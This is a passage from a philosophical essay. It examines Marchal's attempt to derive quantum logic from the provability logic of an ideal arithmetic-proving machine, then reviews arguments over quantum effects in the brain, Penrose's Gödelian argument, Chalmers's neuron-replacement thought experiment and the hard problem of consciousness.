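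Marchal removes the need for a physical computation by assuming that arithmetic is true whether or not a physical universe exists. Whether a program ever reaches a given state is a question of arithmetic. It does if, for some number n, the program is in that state after n steps, and anyone can check a proposed n by calculation. True statements of this kind cover every step the dovetailer would take, even if no computer ever runs it.

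However, the independent truth of these statements doesn't entail that they produce experiences. Marchal says that Alice's film is only a description of a computation, and someone could say the same about a set of true statements. He can answer that a film records one sequence of states, while arithmetic also determines what would have followed from every other starting point. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that arithmetic can produce a toothache without a machine, so Marchal needs this as a further premise. Anyone who already accepts it hardly needs the eighth step, because arithmetic then contains the dovetailer's whole run, however small the universe is.

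Physical matter could also exist without contributing anything to experience. Marchal rejects such matter using Ockham's razor, the principle that a theory shouldn't assume more than it needs. He thinks the eighth step lets him use a weaker form of the razor than he would otherwise need. But the razor favours the simpler of two theories only if both explain the same facts. Marchal accepts that a version of his argument based on the razor alone succeeds only if he can derive the laws of physics from the computations. The same condition should apply after the eighth step, because a physical law of gravity explains why pens fall, but arithmetic doesn't without the missing weights.

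## Does Marchal's logic of machines yield quantum mechanics?

Without the missing weights, Marchal can't calculate ordinary probabilities, so in the second half of his 2004 paper he looks only for the rules that statements with probability 1 would obey. He asks what an ideally correct machine could prove about itself, derives the rules of physical certainty from the answer, and compares them with the rules that quantum theory gives for results that are certain.

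### What a machine can prove about itself

The machine is a program that proves theorems of arithmetic. It uses classical logic, can prove general statements by induction, and never proves anything false. One example is a program that proves the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, which lets such a machine prove things about its own proofs.

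Write B(p) for "the machine proves p", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies". The machine then satisfies three conditions:

- If it proves p, it also proves B(p).
- It proves B(p → q) → (B(p) → B(q)).
- It proves B(p) → B(B(p)).

Since the machine is always correct, B(p) → p is true for every p. But the logician Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that the machine can prove B(p) → p only if it already proves p. The proof uses a sentence k, constructed by Gödel's method, for which the machine proves that k is equivalent to B(k) → p. Suppose the machine also proves B(p) → p.

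1. From k, the machine can derive B(k) → p. By the first two conditions, it therefore proves B(k) → B(B(k) → p), and so B(k) → (B(B(k)) → B(p)).
2. By the third condition it proves B(k) → B(B(k)), so it also proves B(k) → B(p).
3. It proves B(p) → p by assumption, so it proves B(k) → p.
4. That is equivalent to k, so it proves k, and by the first condition B(k). Together with step 3, this gives p.

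Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let f be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The machine is consistent if ¬B(f) is true, and ¬B(f) is equivalent to B(f) → f. By Löb's theorem, the machine can prove this only if it proves f, so a consistent machine can't prove its own consistency. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) traces the difficulty to "nonstandard" numbers, which Peano arithmetic can't distinguish from ordinary ones. The axioms allow the number that codes a proof of f to be nonstandard, in which case it wouldn't correspond to an actual proof.

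In 1976 Robert Solovay worked out the complete logic of B in two versions. One, which Marchal calls G, contains the laws that the machine can prove, and needs only the second condition and Löb's theorem as axioms, in the form B(B(p) → p) → B(p). The other, G*, contains all the laws that are true of the machine. It adds B(p) → p for every p. The machine's consistency belongs to G* but not to G, and Marchal is interested in this gap between what is true of a machine and what it can prove. (Penrose uses Gödel's theorem to argue that minds aren't machines at all.)

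An algorithm can decide whether a formula belongs to G, and another can do the same for G*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, G is the same for many different theories of arithmetic. This suits Marchal, who wants physics to be the same for every machine.

### Knowing and betting

So far the machine describes itself from outside, as a set of coded proofs. Marchal needs a first-person view because his probabilities concern what a person will experience. He builds one from the definition of knowledge as correct belief, which Plato discusses in the *Theaetetus*, and adds two variants of his own.

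| Variant | Definition | Can the machine prove that it holds of 1 + 1 = 2? | Can the machine prove that it never holds of both p and ¬p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving | B(p) | Yes | No |
| Knowing | B(p), and p is true | Yes | Yes |
| Betting | B(p), and p is consistent | No | Yes |
| Betting correctly | B(p), p is consistent, and p is true | No | Yes |

Here "p is consistent" means that the machine doesn't prove ¬p. All four variants apply to the same statements, because whatever a correct machine proves is both true and consistent. But the machine can't prove that they coincide. For the contradiction f, proving and knowing are equivalent only if the machine never proves f, which means that it is consistent, and it can't prove its own consistency. For the same reason, it can't prove that it bets on 1 + 1 = 2.

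Marchal identifies betting with physical certainty. He gives a statement probability 1 only if it is true in every continuation of the person's state and at least one continuation exists. Logicians model B with a set of possible worlds, some of which have access to others. B(p) holds in a world if p is true in every world it has access to. A world with access to no others therefore satisfies B(p) for every p, even a contradiction, because there is no accessible world where p is false. Requiring p to be consistent excludes such worlds. In *The 12 systems*, an online discussion in which he answers Knight's questions (Knight, 2013), Marchal calls betting "the observable" and betting correctly "the experienceable".

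### The logic of an electron

Quantum logic began with a 1936 paper by Garrett Birkhoff and von Neumann. In classical logic, "and" distributes over "or":

A and (B or C) = (A and B) or (A and C)

Dalla Chiara and Giuntini (2008), in *Quantum Logics*, use the spin of an electron to show how this law fails. For an electron whose spin points right, let A be "the spin is right", B "the spin is up" and C "the spin is down", and count a statement as true only if a measurement would certainly confirm it. A is true, and so is "B or C", because a vertical measurement always gives one or the other. The left side of the law is therefore true. But no state makes both "right" and "up" certain, or both "right" and "down", so the right side is false.

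The reason is that quantum theory represents states as directions in a Hilbert space, a space where one can add states and measure the angles between them. For the electron's spin, "up" and "down" are two perpendicular lines. "Up or down" is the smallest flat space that contains both lines, which is the whole plane, and the state "right" lies in that plane but on neither line.

Minimal quantum logic, or orthologic, gives up the distributive law of classical logic but keeps others, such as the equivalence of p and "not not p". The subspaces of a Hilbert space also obey the stronger orthomodular law: if A implies B, then B is equivalent to "A or (B and not A)". Orthologic alone is weak evidence of quantum physics. The philosophers Wesley Holliday and Matthew Mandelkern, for instance, have used it to analyse the words "might" and "must".

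Robert Goldblatt (1974), in *Semantic analysis of orthologic*, connected orthologic with a logic of necessity. Write □p for "p is necessary" and ◇p for "p is possible", that is, ¬□¬p. His translation replaces each simple statement p with □◇p and each "not A" with □¬A, and leaves "and" alone. A formula is a theorem of orthologic exactly when its translation is a theorem of a system named after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, whose characteristic axiom is

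p → □◇p

The possible worlds in this system can be quantum states, with access between any two that aren't perpendicular. Access always runs both ways, which the axiom expresses, but it doesn't carry over from one step to the next. "Up" has access to "right", and "right" has access to "down", but "up" has no access to "down" because the two are perpendicular.

### From arithmetic to the quantum axiom

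Access between the worlds of provability logic has the opposite features. It is transitive but never runs both ways, so Marchal needs another reason for the axiom to hold. He finds one by restricting p to statements that a computation can verify, such as "the dovetailer eventually reaches this state". If such a statement is true, the machine can prove it by running the computation that verifies it. *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014) credits Albert Visser with the proof that adding p → B(p) for simple statements gives the complete logic of B under this restriction.

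The quantum axiom now follows if □ stands for betting. Suppose p is true and verifiable. The machine then proves both p and B(p). A bet on ¬p would require p to be unprovable, so the machine can prove that it doesn't bet on ¬p. Since it never proves anything false, it doesn't also prove that it does bet on ¬p. It therefore bets that it doesn't bet on ¬p, which is □◇p.

Marchal calls the axiom the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation", although it contains no time, energy or amplitudes. He shows that knowing and correct betting also lead to it, and applies Goldblatt's translation in reverse to get three "arithmetical quantum logics". He leaves open whether they obey the orthomodular law and whether they violate Bell's inequalities. He says he doesn't know whether having three such logics is good or bad news for his hypothesis.

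### Are the resulting logics quantum?

Goldblatt's theorem relies on two features of Brouwer's system that betting lacks. In Brouwer's system the axiom holds for every statement, not only simple ones, and whatever is provable is also necessary. Marchal notes both differences but thinks the translation still gives reasonable quantum logics. A calculation with "not not p" shows that the translation doesn't give a reasonable quantum logic for betting.

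Let X be the translation of p. X is itself a bet, and any bet requires the machine to be consistent. "Not not p" translates as a bet that the machine doesn't bet on ¬X, so it is true only if the machine can prove that it doesn't bet on ¬X. Gödel's theorem allows a machine to be consistent but prove B(f), its own inconsistency, though such a machine isn't correct. It would prove ¬X, because X requires consistency, and since it is consistent, it would bet on ¬X. To prove that it doesn't bet on ¬X, Marchal's machine would therefore have to prove that it isn't such a machine, which means proving B(B(f)) → B(f). By Löb's theorem, with B(f) in place of p, it can do that only if it proves B(f), and a correct machine doesn't.

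"Not not p" is therefore false for every p, even when p is "1 + 1 = 2", whose translation is true. Quantum logic defines "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)", and every statement of that form is false by the same argument. So "p or q" doesn't follow from "p" in the logic that Marchal identifies with physical certainty, which means that logic isn't an orthologic, let alone the logic of a Hilbert space.

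Knowing fails in the other direction. Marchal points out that its logic corresponds to intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a statement means claiming to have a proof of it. For verifiable statements, Goldblatt's translation then does the same thing as an older one, which replaces each simple p with "not not p" and changes nothing else. In *The Goldblatt Translation Between Orthologic and KTB, Revisited*, Almeida (2023) recalls Valery Glivenko's 1929 theorem that a formula is a law of classical logic exactly when this older translation of it is a law of intuitionistic logic. The "quantum" logic of knowing therefore contains every classical law, including the distributive one. Betting correctly gives the same result, because its "not" follows intuitionistic rules in all the worlds where the machine is consistent.

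Under Goldblatt's translation, these results also settle the question about Bell's inequality. One logical form of the inequality is the rule that if A and B are true, then either "A and C" or "B and not C" is true. Knowing and betting correctly both satisfy this rule, as classical physics does. Betting violates it, but only because it makes every "or" false, which quantum physics does not do.

Marchal could look for a different translation, but he would need a reason for choosing it that didn't depend on already knowing the quantum answer.

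### Progress since 2004

The main later result is a finite set of axioms for the logic of betting, found by Eric Vandenbussche in work that Marchal lists as an unpublished manuscript from 2005. Vandenbussche noticed that one can define proving in terms of betting, because the machine proves p exactly when it bets on p or doesn't bet on 1 + 1 = 2. This works because a machine that fails to bet on 1 + 1 = 2 must be inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine proves everything. The method doesn't extend to betting correctly, for which Marchal still had no finite set of axioms in 2014.

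*The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* (Marchal, 2015) presents Vandenbussche's solution and states the problems that remain. In the abstract, Marchal claims only that the machine's logic "can lead to a comparison" with quantum logic. In a seminar announcement, *The theology of numbers* (Marchal, 2015), he says that the two logics fit "very well together". Vandenbussche's axioms describe the logic of betting more compactly but do not support that claim.

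Even a perfect match with orthologic would have left most of quantum mechanics to derive. Orthologic has no Hilbert space, law of motion or physical constants. It has no probabilities between 0 and 1, so it can't express the Born rule. Recovering the full structure of Hilbert space would have been a much greater success, because the mathematician Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that the Born rule is the only consistent way to assign probabilities to the subspaces of a Hilbert space with three or more dimensions.

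Logics like Marchal's may not be able to reproduce that structure, though. *Quantum logic is undecidable* (Fritz, 2016) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether given equations and right angles between subspaces imply a further equation. Marchal's logics are all decidable, so they can't reproduce these conditional laws exactly.

### What would a match have confirmed?

Marchal would count a mismatch between the machine's physics and observed physics as evidence against computationalism. This commitment is unusual and welcome in a theory of mind, but the test depends heavily on how he sets it up.

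The theorems about B concern arithmetic and hold whether or not minds are computations. *Hard Provability Logics* (2019) lists the logics of Solovay and Visser among well-known results, without mentioning minds or physics. Only Marchal's definitions, such as his identification of certainty with betting, connect the theorems with experience. If the logics don't match quantum logic, a computationalist can blame the definitions. Marchal also had three candidate logics, so a resemblance between any one of them and quantum logic would have been less surprising than if he had had only one.

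The definitions don't fit Marchal's own thought experiment very well. "Some computation leads from the scan in Brussels to a traveller in Moscow" is a true and verifiable statement, so the machine bets on it, and it bets on the corresponding statement about Washington for the same reason. Both come out as certain, whereas the traveller gave each city a probability of ½. The traveller couldn't predict which copy he would turn out to be, and no statement of arithmetic expresses that.

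Marchal treats the possible worlds of provability logic as continuations of a person's state. For example, when the traveller arrives in Moscow, he adds "I am in Moscow" to what he already believes, without contradiction. But a correct machine can also add "I am inconsistent" to its axioms without contradiction, and this produces a world that no computation leads to. Such worlds make "not not p" fail. A better model of the traveller's future would exclude them, but its logic would no longer be the one Solovay and Visser worked out.

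### Are sensations truths that a machine can't prove?

Marchal claims that his theory improves on ordinary physics by having a place for sensations. Like the logic of B, the logic of betting has two versions. One describes what the machine can prove about its bets, and the other describes what is true of them. Marchal takes the difference between the two to describe sensations, because it consists of truths about what the machine observes that the machine can't communicate by proof. The logic of betting correctly has the same kind of difference, but the logic of knowing doesn't, because its two versions are identical.

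The proposal captures one feature of sensations, which is that people in pain are sure of it but can't prove to anyone else what it feels like. However, Marchal's abstract calls sensations "incommunicable physical knowledge". By his own definition, a machine doesn't know a truth it can't prove, whereas somebody with a toothache certainly knows about it.

A defender could answer that having a sensation means being in a certain state, not knowing a statement about it. The machine bets on 1 + 1 = 2 but can't prove that it does. But the fact that it makes this bet is one of the truths in the gap, and nothing about that fact suggests a pain or a colour. It is unprovable only because it implies that the machine is consistent.

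It isn't private either. Mathematicians routinely prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic in stronger theories such as set theory and publish the proofs. An algorithm can even list every law in the gap. The list is the same for all the machines Marchal considers, whatever their senses and surroundings, so it can't account for the difference between the taste of coffee and the sound of a violin.

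## Does the mind need more than classical computation?

Marchal assumes that a mind is a computation. Most neuroscientists make a similar assumption about the brain, without drawing his conclusions about physics. If they are right, ordinary signals between neurons explain perception, memory and choice without the quantum events that Eccles and Stapp rely on.

*Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) compares quantum explanations of thought with explaining bird flight by the bonds between atoms in a feather. The bonds make the feather stiff, but someone who knows the wing's shape, stiffness and strength can explain flight without mentioning the bonds. Similarly, quantum mechanics explains how electrons move through a computer's transistors, but engineers design the circuits so that single quantum events don't change the results.

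Litt and colleagues treat quantum events in the brain as noise that averages out, and their main evidence is timing. Knowing when a neuron fires to within about a thousandth of a second captures nearly all the information in its signals. Even the barn owl's exceptionally precise hearing resolves time only to about a millionth of a second. Tegmark estimates that superpositions in the brain last less than a trillionth of a second.

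This is a good argument against the idea that the brain computes with long-lasting superpositions, but a weaker one against Eccles, because the tunnelling events he proposes don't have to last.

Koch and Hepp (2006) argue in *Quantum mechanics in the brain* that every nerve impulse and every signal across a synapse involves thousands of ions or transmitter molecules, whose interactions destroy coherent quantum states. Neurons can therefore exchange only classical information, since each one either fires at a given moment or doesn't.

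Jedlicka (2017) replies in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* that small fluctuations needn't average out in a system that amplifies them. Networks of neurons produce "avalanches", bursts of activity that are mostly small but occasionally very large. This suggests that the networks operate near a critical point between order and disorder, where disturbing a single neuron has a small chance of setting off an avalanche. Koch later conceded that chaos in the brain might amplify quantum fluctuations until they affect what a person chooses.

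Amplifying quantum fluctuations would give Eccles and Stapp the undetermined alternatives they need. But a network that does this also amplifies thermal fluctuations, which are a larger source of noise in neurons. Amplification does not add a new kind of computation either, since an ordinary computer with a random number generator can select among possible answers by chance.

The evidence has changed little since 2006. In *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026) conclude that no study has demonstrated entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems. They separate this question from the use of quantum mathematics in psychology. For example, a person's answer to a question can depend on the question before it, much as measuring an electron's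 spin along one axis can affect the result of a later measurement along another. Quantum probability can describe such effects whether or not the brain contains any relevant quantum states.

The most direct claim of entanglement in the brain comes from scans by Kerskens and Pérez. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, a 2025 defence of quantum theories, says their unusual MRI method detected a signal that followed the heartbeat. The signal was present in waking people, changed in sleep and correlated with short-term memory. The defence objects that a critic of the entanglement interpretation offered no classical explanation of the signal. But Arias-Carrión and colleagues point to blood flow and movement as possible causes, and either could easily produce a signal tied to the heartbeat.

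### Would a quantum brain still be a computer?

The brain certainly uses quantum effects in the sense that its chemistry depends on them. That does not settle whether they make it compute faster, and neither point settles whether the brain does something that no computer could do, however slowly.

The case that quantum computing is faster usually starts with Shor's algorithm, which would let a quantum computer factor large numbers far faster than any known classical method. Litt and colleagues reply that people are bad at factoring large numbers. A quantum method may also have no advantage on problems of ordinary size. For every problem size n up to 53, a quantum method that took 9,000 × n⁷ steps would be slower than a classical method that took 2ⁿ steps.

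A quantum brain would also need to correct errors. An ordinary computer can store three copies of a digit and use the majority value, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied, and checking it directly may destroy the superposition. Engineers avoid these problems by using entangled particles and carefully chosen joint measurements. Litt and colleagues think it implausible that evolution produced such a scheme when simpler classical ones were available.

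Hameroff replied in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer* that quantum computing in microtubules is compatible with ordinary computing by neurons, and questioned whether neurons alone could produce the synchronised gamma rhythm that often accompanies consciousness. However, networks of inhibitory neurons can produce such rhythms by ordinary signalling. *Conscious active inference II* (2025) suggests that collapses in microtubules may let the brain make exact inferences for perception and the control of movement. But catching a ball needs only a timely approximate inference, and exact inference is so hard in general that even a quantum computer probably couldn't do it quickly.

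Even if the brain turns out to be a quantum computer, an ordinary computer could still simulate it. Describing one electron's spin takes two amplitudes, two electrons take four, and n electrons take 2ⁿ. The simulator stores these amplitudes, updates them by multiplication and addition at each step, and applies the Born rule at the end to get the probabilities of the results. It can make the rounding errors arbitrarily small.

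Simulating many electrons on a classical computer is difficult because their quantum state has so many amplitudes. Thirty electrons need about a billion, which fit in the memory of a good laptop. Three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program can save memory by recalculating amplitudes whenever it needs them, but it then takes enormously longer. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* describes a widespread view that universal Turing machines can't simulate the brain *efficiently*, and quantum computing could establish no more than that.

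Computationalism doesn't require that an ordinary computer be able to simulate the mind efficiently. If the doctor's patient had a quantum brain, an ordinary computer would be too slow for them to hold a conversation, and the doctor would have to supply a quantum computer. But the patient's mind would still be a computation. On Marchal's view, even the ordinary computer would be enough, because the patient wouldn't notice the delay if the machine simulated their surroundings at the same pace.

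Penrose argues that the brain does something no computer can. Suppose a program could prove everything about whole numbers that a human mathematician could. If the program is consistent, Gödel's method produces a true sentence that it can't prove. Penrose says the mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so neither this program nor any other matches the mathematician. Since a computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, he proposes that this ability comes from a new, uncomputable kind of quantum collapse. The standard reply is that the mathematician can see only that the sentence is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove that conditional too. To know that the sentence itself is true, the mathematician would have to know that a program matching all of human mathematical reasoning never contradicts itself. Gödel's theorem doesn't establish this, and human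 reasoning is not obviously consistent.

### What would a random or chosen event change?

A computer that follows fixed rules can't produce truly random results, so it would differ from a brain that depends on quantum chance. The doctor could remove this difference by adding a small radioactive source to the digital brain. The patient couldn't tell true randomness from a good imitation, so anyone who claims that experience requires true randomness would need to give a reason.

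Randomness also doesn't let a machine solve problems that an ordinary computer can't. Suppose a program tosses coins and gives the right answer more than half the time. An ordinary computer can follow the program through every possible sequence of tosses and choose the answer that comes up in more than half of them.

If the mind influences events in the brain, a simulation that follows the Born rule may not match the brain's behavior. Suppose a computer simulates all of a woman's synapses correctly by that rule. If Eccles is right, her real synapses release transmitter on 35 of every 100 impulses when she tries to move a finger, while the simulated ones stay at 30. The simulated finger might never move. Under Stapp's original theory, the computer can calculate the smooth evolution of her brain and draw random answers with the right odds, but it cannot work out when she will put the next question.

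A programmer could repair either simulation if the mind's influence followed a computable rule. The mind's intentions would then be part of a larger computation, even if they were not physical. Eccles and Stapp can reject computationalism only if no such rule exists, and neither shows this. Quantum mechanics gives their theories a place for the mind to act, but it doesn't make the mind's choices uncomputable.

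### Can separate parts make one thought?

Stapp argues, independently of any claim about free will, that classical physics can't account for the unity of experience. In *Why Classical Mechanics Cannot Naturally Accommodate Consciousness But Quantum Mechanics Can* (1995), he imagines simulating a classical brain with a grid of tiny computers, one at each point. Each stores a few numbers, such as the strength of the electric field there, and receives information only from its neighbours. No single computer could hold anything as complex as the sight of a whole room. An outside observer who surveyed all the numbers together might recognise the pattern, just as a viewer recognises a face in the dots on a television screen. But the classical brain contains only the separate numbers, and they determine everything it does. Stapp concludes that classical physics has no place for a thought as a single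 thing.

He then counts the numbers needed for a quantum description. If there are N points with M numbers at each, and each number is a whole number between −L and L, the classical description needs N × M storage registers. The quantum description needs an amplitude for every possible state of the entire brain. Each amplitude takes two registers, one for its size and one for its angle, so the total is

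2 × (2L + 1)ᴹᴺ

The table gives the totals for the simplest case, with one number at each point that can be −1, 0 or 1.

| Points | Classical registers | Quantum registers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 118,098 |
| 100 | 100 | about 10⁴⁸ |

Every quantum register refers to a state of the whole brain. According to Stapp, such a state can therefore correspond to a belief, and the collapse that makes the state actual is the conscious experience of that belief.

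A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, can answer that a thought is one thing because its parts work together. A concertgoer who sees a violinist and hears the violin can compare the two, describe them in one sentence and later remember them as one event. All of this could result from signals between neighbouring neurons. Stapp objects that in classical physics such a whole is only a collection of parts, with no effects beyond theirs. But a collection of parts can still have effects as a whole, as when a traffic jam delays drivers.

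Stapp's better reply is that a traffic jam is a whole only if somebody regards it as one, whereas a thought seems whole to the person having it. Functional unity explains why people report a unified experience, but it explains less clearly why they have one. This gives a reason to doubt functionalism, but it supports a quantum account only if quantum wholes have the kind of unity that experience has.

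Having a register for each whole state doesn't show that a system has a unified mind. Stapp gets from the classical to the quantum description by first giving a probability to every possible state of the classical brain. This list already has a register for each whole state, before any quantum theory comes in. A weather forecaster could make a similar list for the atmosphere without giving the atmosphere a unified mind. Stapp could reply that the forecaster's probabilities express only ignorance, while amplitudes are part of nature. But a rock also has amplitudes for its whole states.

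A register also fixes the number at every point in the brain, but someone can hold the same belief while many of those numbers change. Each belief therefore corresponds to a vast set of registers, and the quantum description doesn't specify which ones belong together. Stapp admits that quantum theory has no definite rule for where collapses happen. He places them at the level of thoughts because this fits experience, and suggests that evolution might have favoured this because random collapses in single neurons would disrupt the brain's work. He thus builds the unity of thought into the theory, much as Bourget found with the boundary of an experience.

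Stapp's argument could even help a computationalist. He says it concerns the information represented in the brain's state, but an ordinary computer simulating a quantum brain would store the same information, with a number for each possible state of the whole brain. If that information were enough for a unified thought, the computer could have one. To rule this out, Stapp has to say that the physical quantum state matters and not just the information, and counting registers doesn't establish that.

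Koch now takes quantum explanations of the unity of experience more seriously than he did in 2006. He co-wrote *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that an experience arises whenever a superposition forms and that entanglement unifies it. But superpositions and entanglement are everywhere, and Neven and colleagues accept that a quantum system may contain many experiencing minds, most of them very simple. They therefore face the same question as Stapp about where one person's experience ends.

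### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that experience depends on how the parts of a brain interact, not on their material. Suppose a surgeon replaces a man's neurons one by one with silicon chips while the man looks at a ripe tomato. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron would have, so the man's behaviour never changes, and he keeps saying he sees bright red. If the silicon brain has no experience, then either all experience vanished when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, or it faded along the way. If it faded, then at some stage the man saw only a dull pink but sincerely insisted it was bright red, even though he could reason perfectly well. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the experience stays the same.

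He also imagines a switch between part of the man's brain and a silicon copy of it. If the copy produced an experience of blue, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour the man sees when he looks at the tomato. Yet the man would notice nothing, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of his brain.

Quantum events that only add randomness don't affect the argument, since the chips could contain a source of randomness with the same probabilities. If neurons shared entangled spins, as Fisher proposes, chips that exchanged only nerve impulses might fail to reproduce the resulting correlations. But the surgeon could use chips that contained such spins or sent one another extra signals.

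Chalmers's argument works against Eccles only if a chip can respond to an intention. A chip that releases transmitter on 30 of every 100 impulses, whatever the man intends, isn't a correct replacement for a neuron, and after enough operations he might be unable to move his finger. His experience could then fade without the strange mismatch between what he feels and what he says, because his behaviour would change too. Stapp can give a similar answer if mental effort can hold a pattern in place only in neurons. Both can therefore resist Chalmers's conclusion, but they have to predict that chips matching the complete physical description of neurons would still fail to function as neurons do.

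The argument is much stronger against anyone who thinks that quantum events are necessary for experience but make no difference to behaviour. It also causes trouble for the collapse theory that Chalmers later developed with McQueen, because on that theory people would act the same way if something unconscious caused collapse. A defender can reply that experience might fade unnoticed, just as some people with brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind. But those patients have impaired judgement, whereas the man whose neurons are replaced with chips reasons as well as he ever did.

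### Why is there any experience at all?

The hard problem of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why brain activity comes with any experience. Explaining how the brain stores memories or controls speech is "easy" by comparison, because it means finding a mechanism that does the job. A complete account of the mechanism still seems to leave open why having it feels like anything. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap.

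Quantum mechanisms also leave experience unexplained. Eccles proposes where experiences act on the brain, and Stapp links each one to a quantum collapse, but neither derives experience from anything physical. Marchal comes closest to attempting an explanation. He describes sensations as truths that a machine can't prove about itself, but he assumes from the start that the right computation preserves experience.

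Another option is to accept experience as a basic feature of the world. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) does this, treating conscious experiences as fundamental ingredients of quantum reality and the observable brain as the product of a series of choices by the mind. This may be true, but it assumes experience exists rather than explaining why. Someone who accepts classical physics could also treat experience as basic. The review *Quantum theories of consciousness* criticizes much recent work in the field as "terminology-driven", with quantum terms taking the place of a mechanism or evidence.

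Experiments with anaesthetics could show which physical processes experience depends on. Hameroff proposed that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states in brain proteins. Litt and colleagues reply that every general anaesthetic then in use acted on ion channels that respond to neurotransmitters, a mechanism that needs no quantum computing. But a 2018 study of 80 mice found that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were about 30 per cent less potent as anaesthetics than isotopes without it. Neven and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison with fruit flies and with brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. If the difference is real, nuclear spin affects anaesthesia, perhaps by changing the rate of a chemical reaction. That would be an important discovery about the brain, but it wouldn't show that a superposition is an experience.

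Under Marchal's hypothesis, a suitable digital machine can have a person's experiences, because the doctor's patient becomes such a machine. Stapp's 1995 theory covers only collapses in human brains and leaves open whether they happen elsewhere, so it does not settle whether a computer could be conscious.

Neven and colleagues propose an experiment that would link a person's brain to a quantum computer. They predict that if the two become entangled, the person will report a richer experience. Any new input to the brain might feel strange, so a fair test would also need a comparison link that exchanged similar signals without creating entanglement. The test depends on signals between the brain and the computer. If the link were cut while the entanglement remained, the no-signalling condition would prevent anything done to the computer from changing the odds of what the person said.
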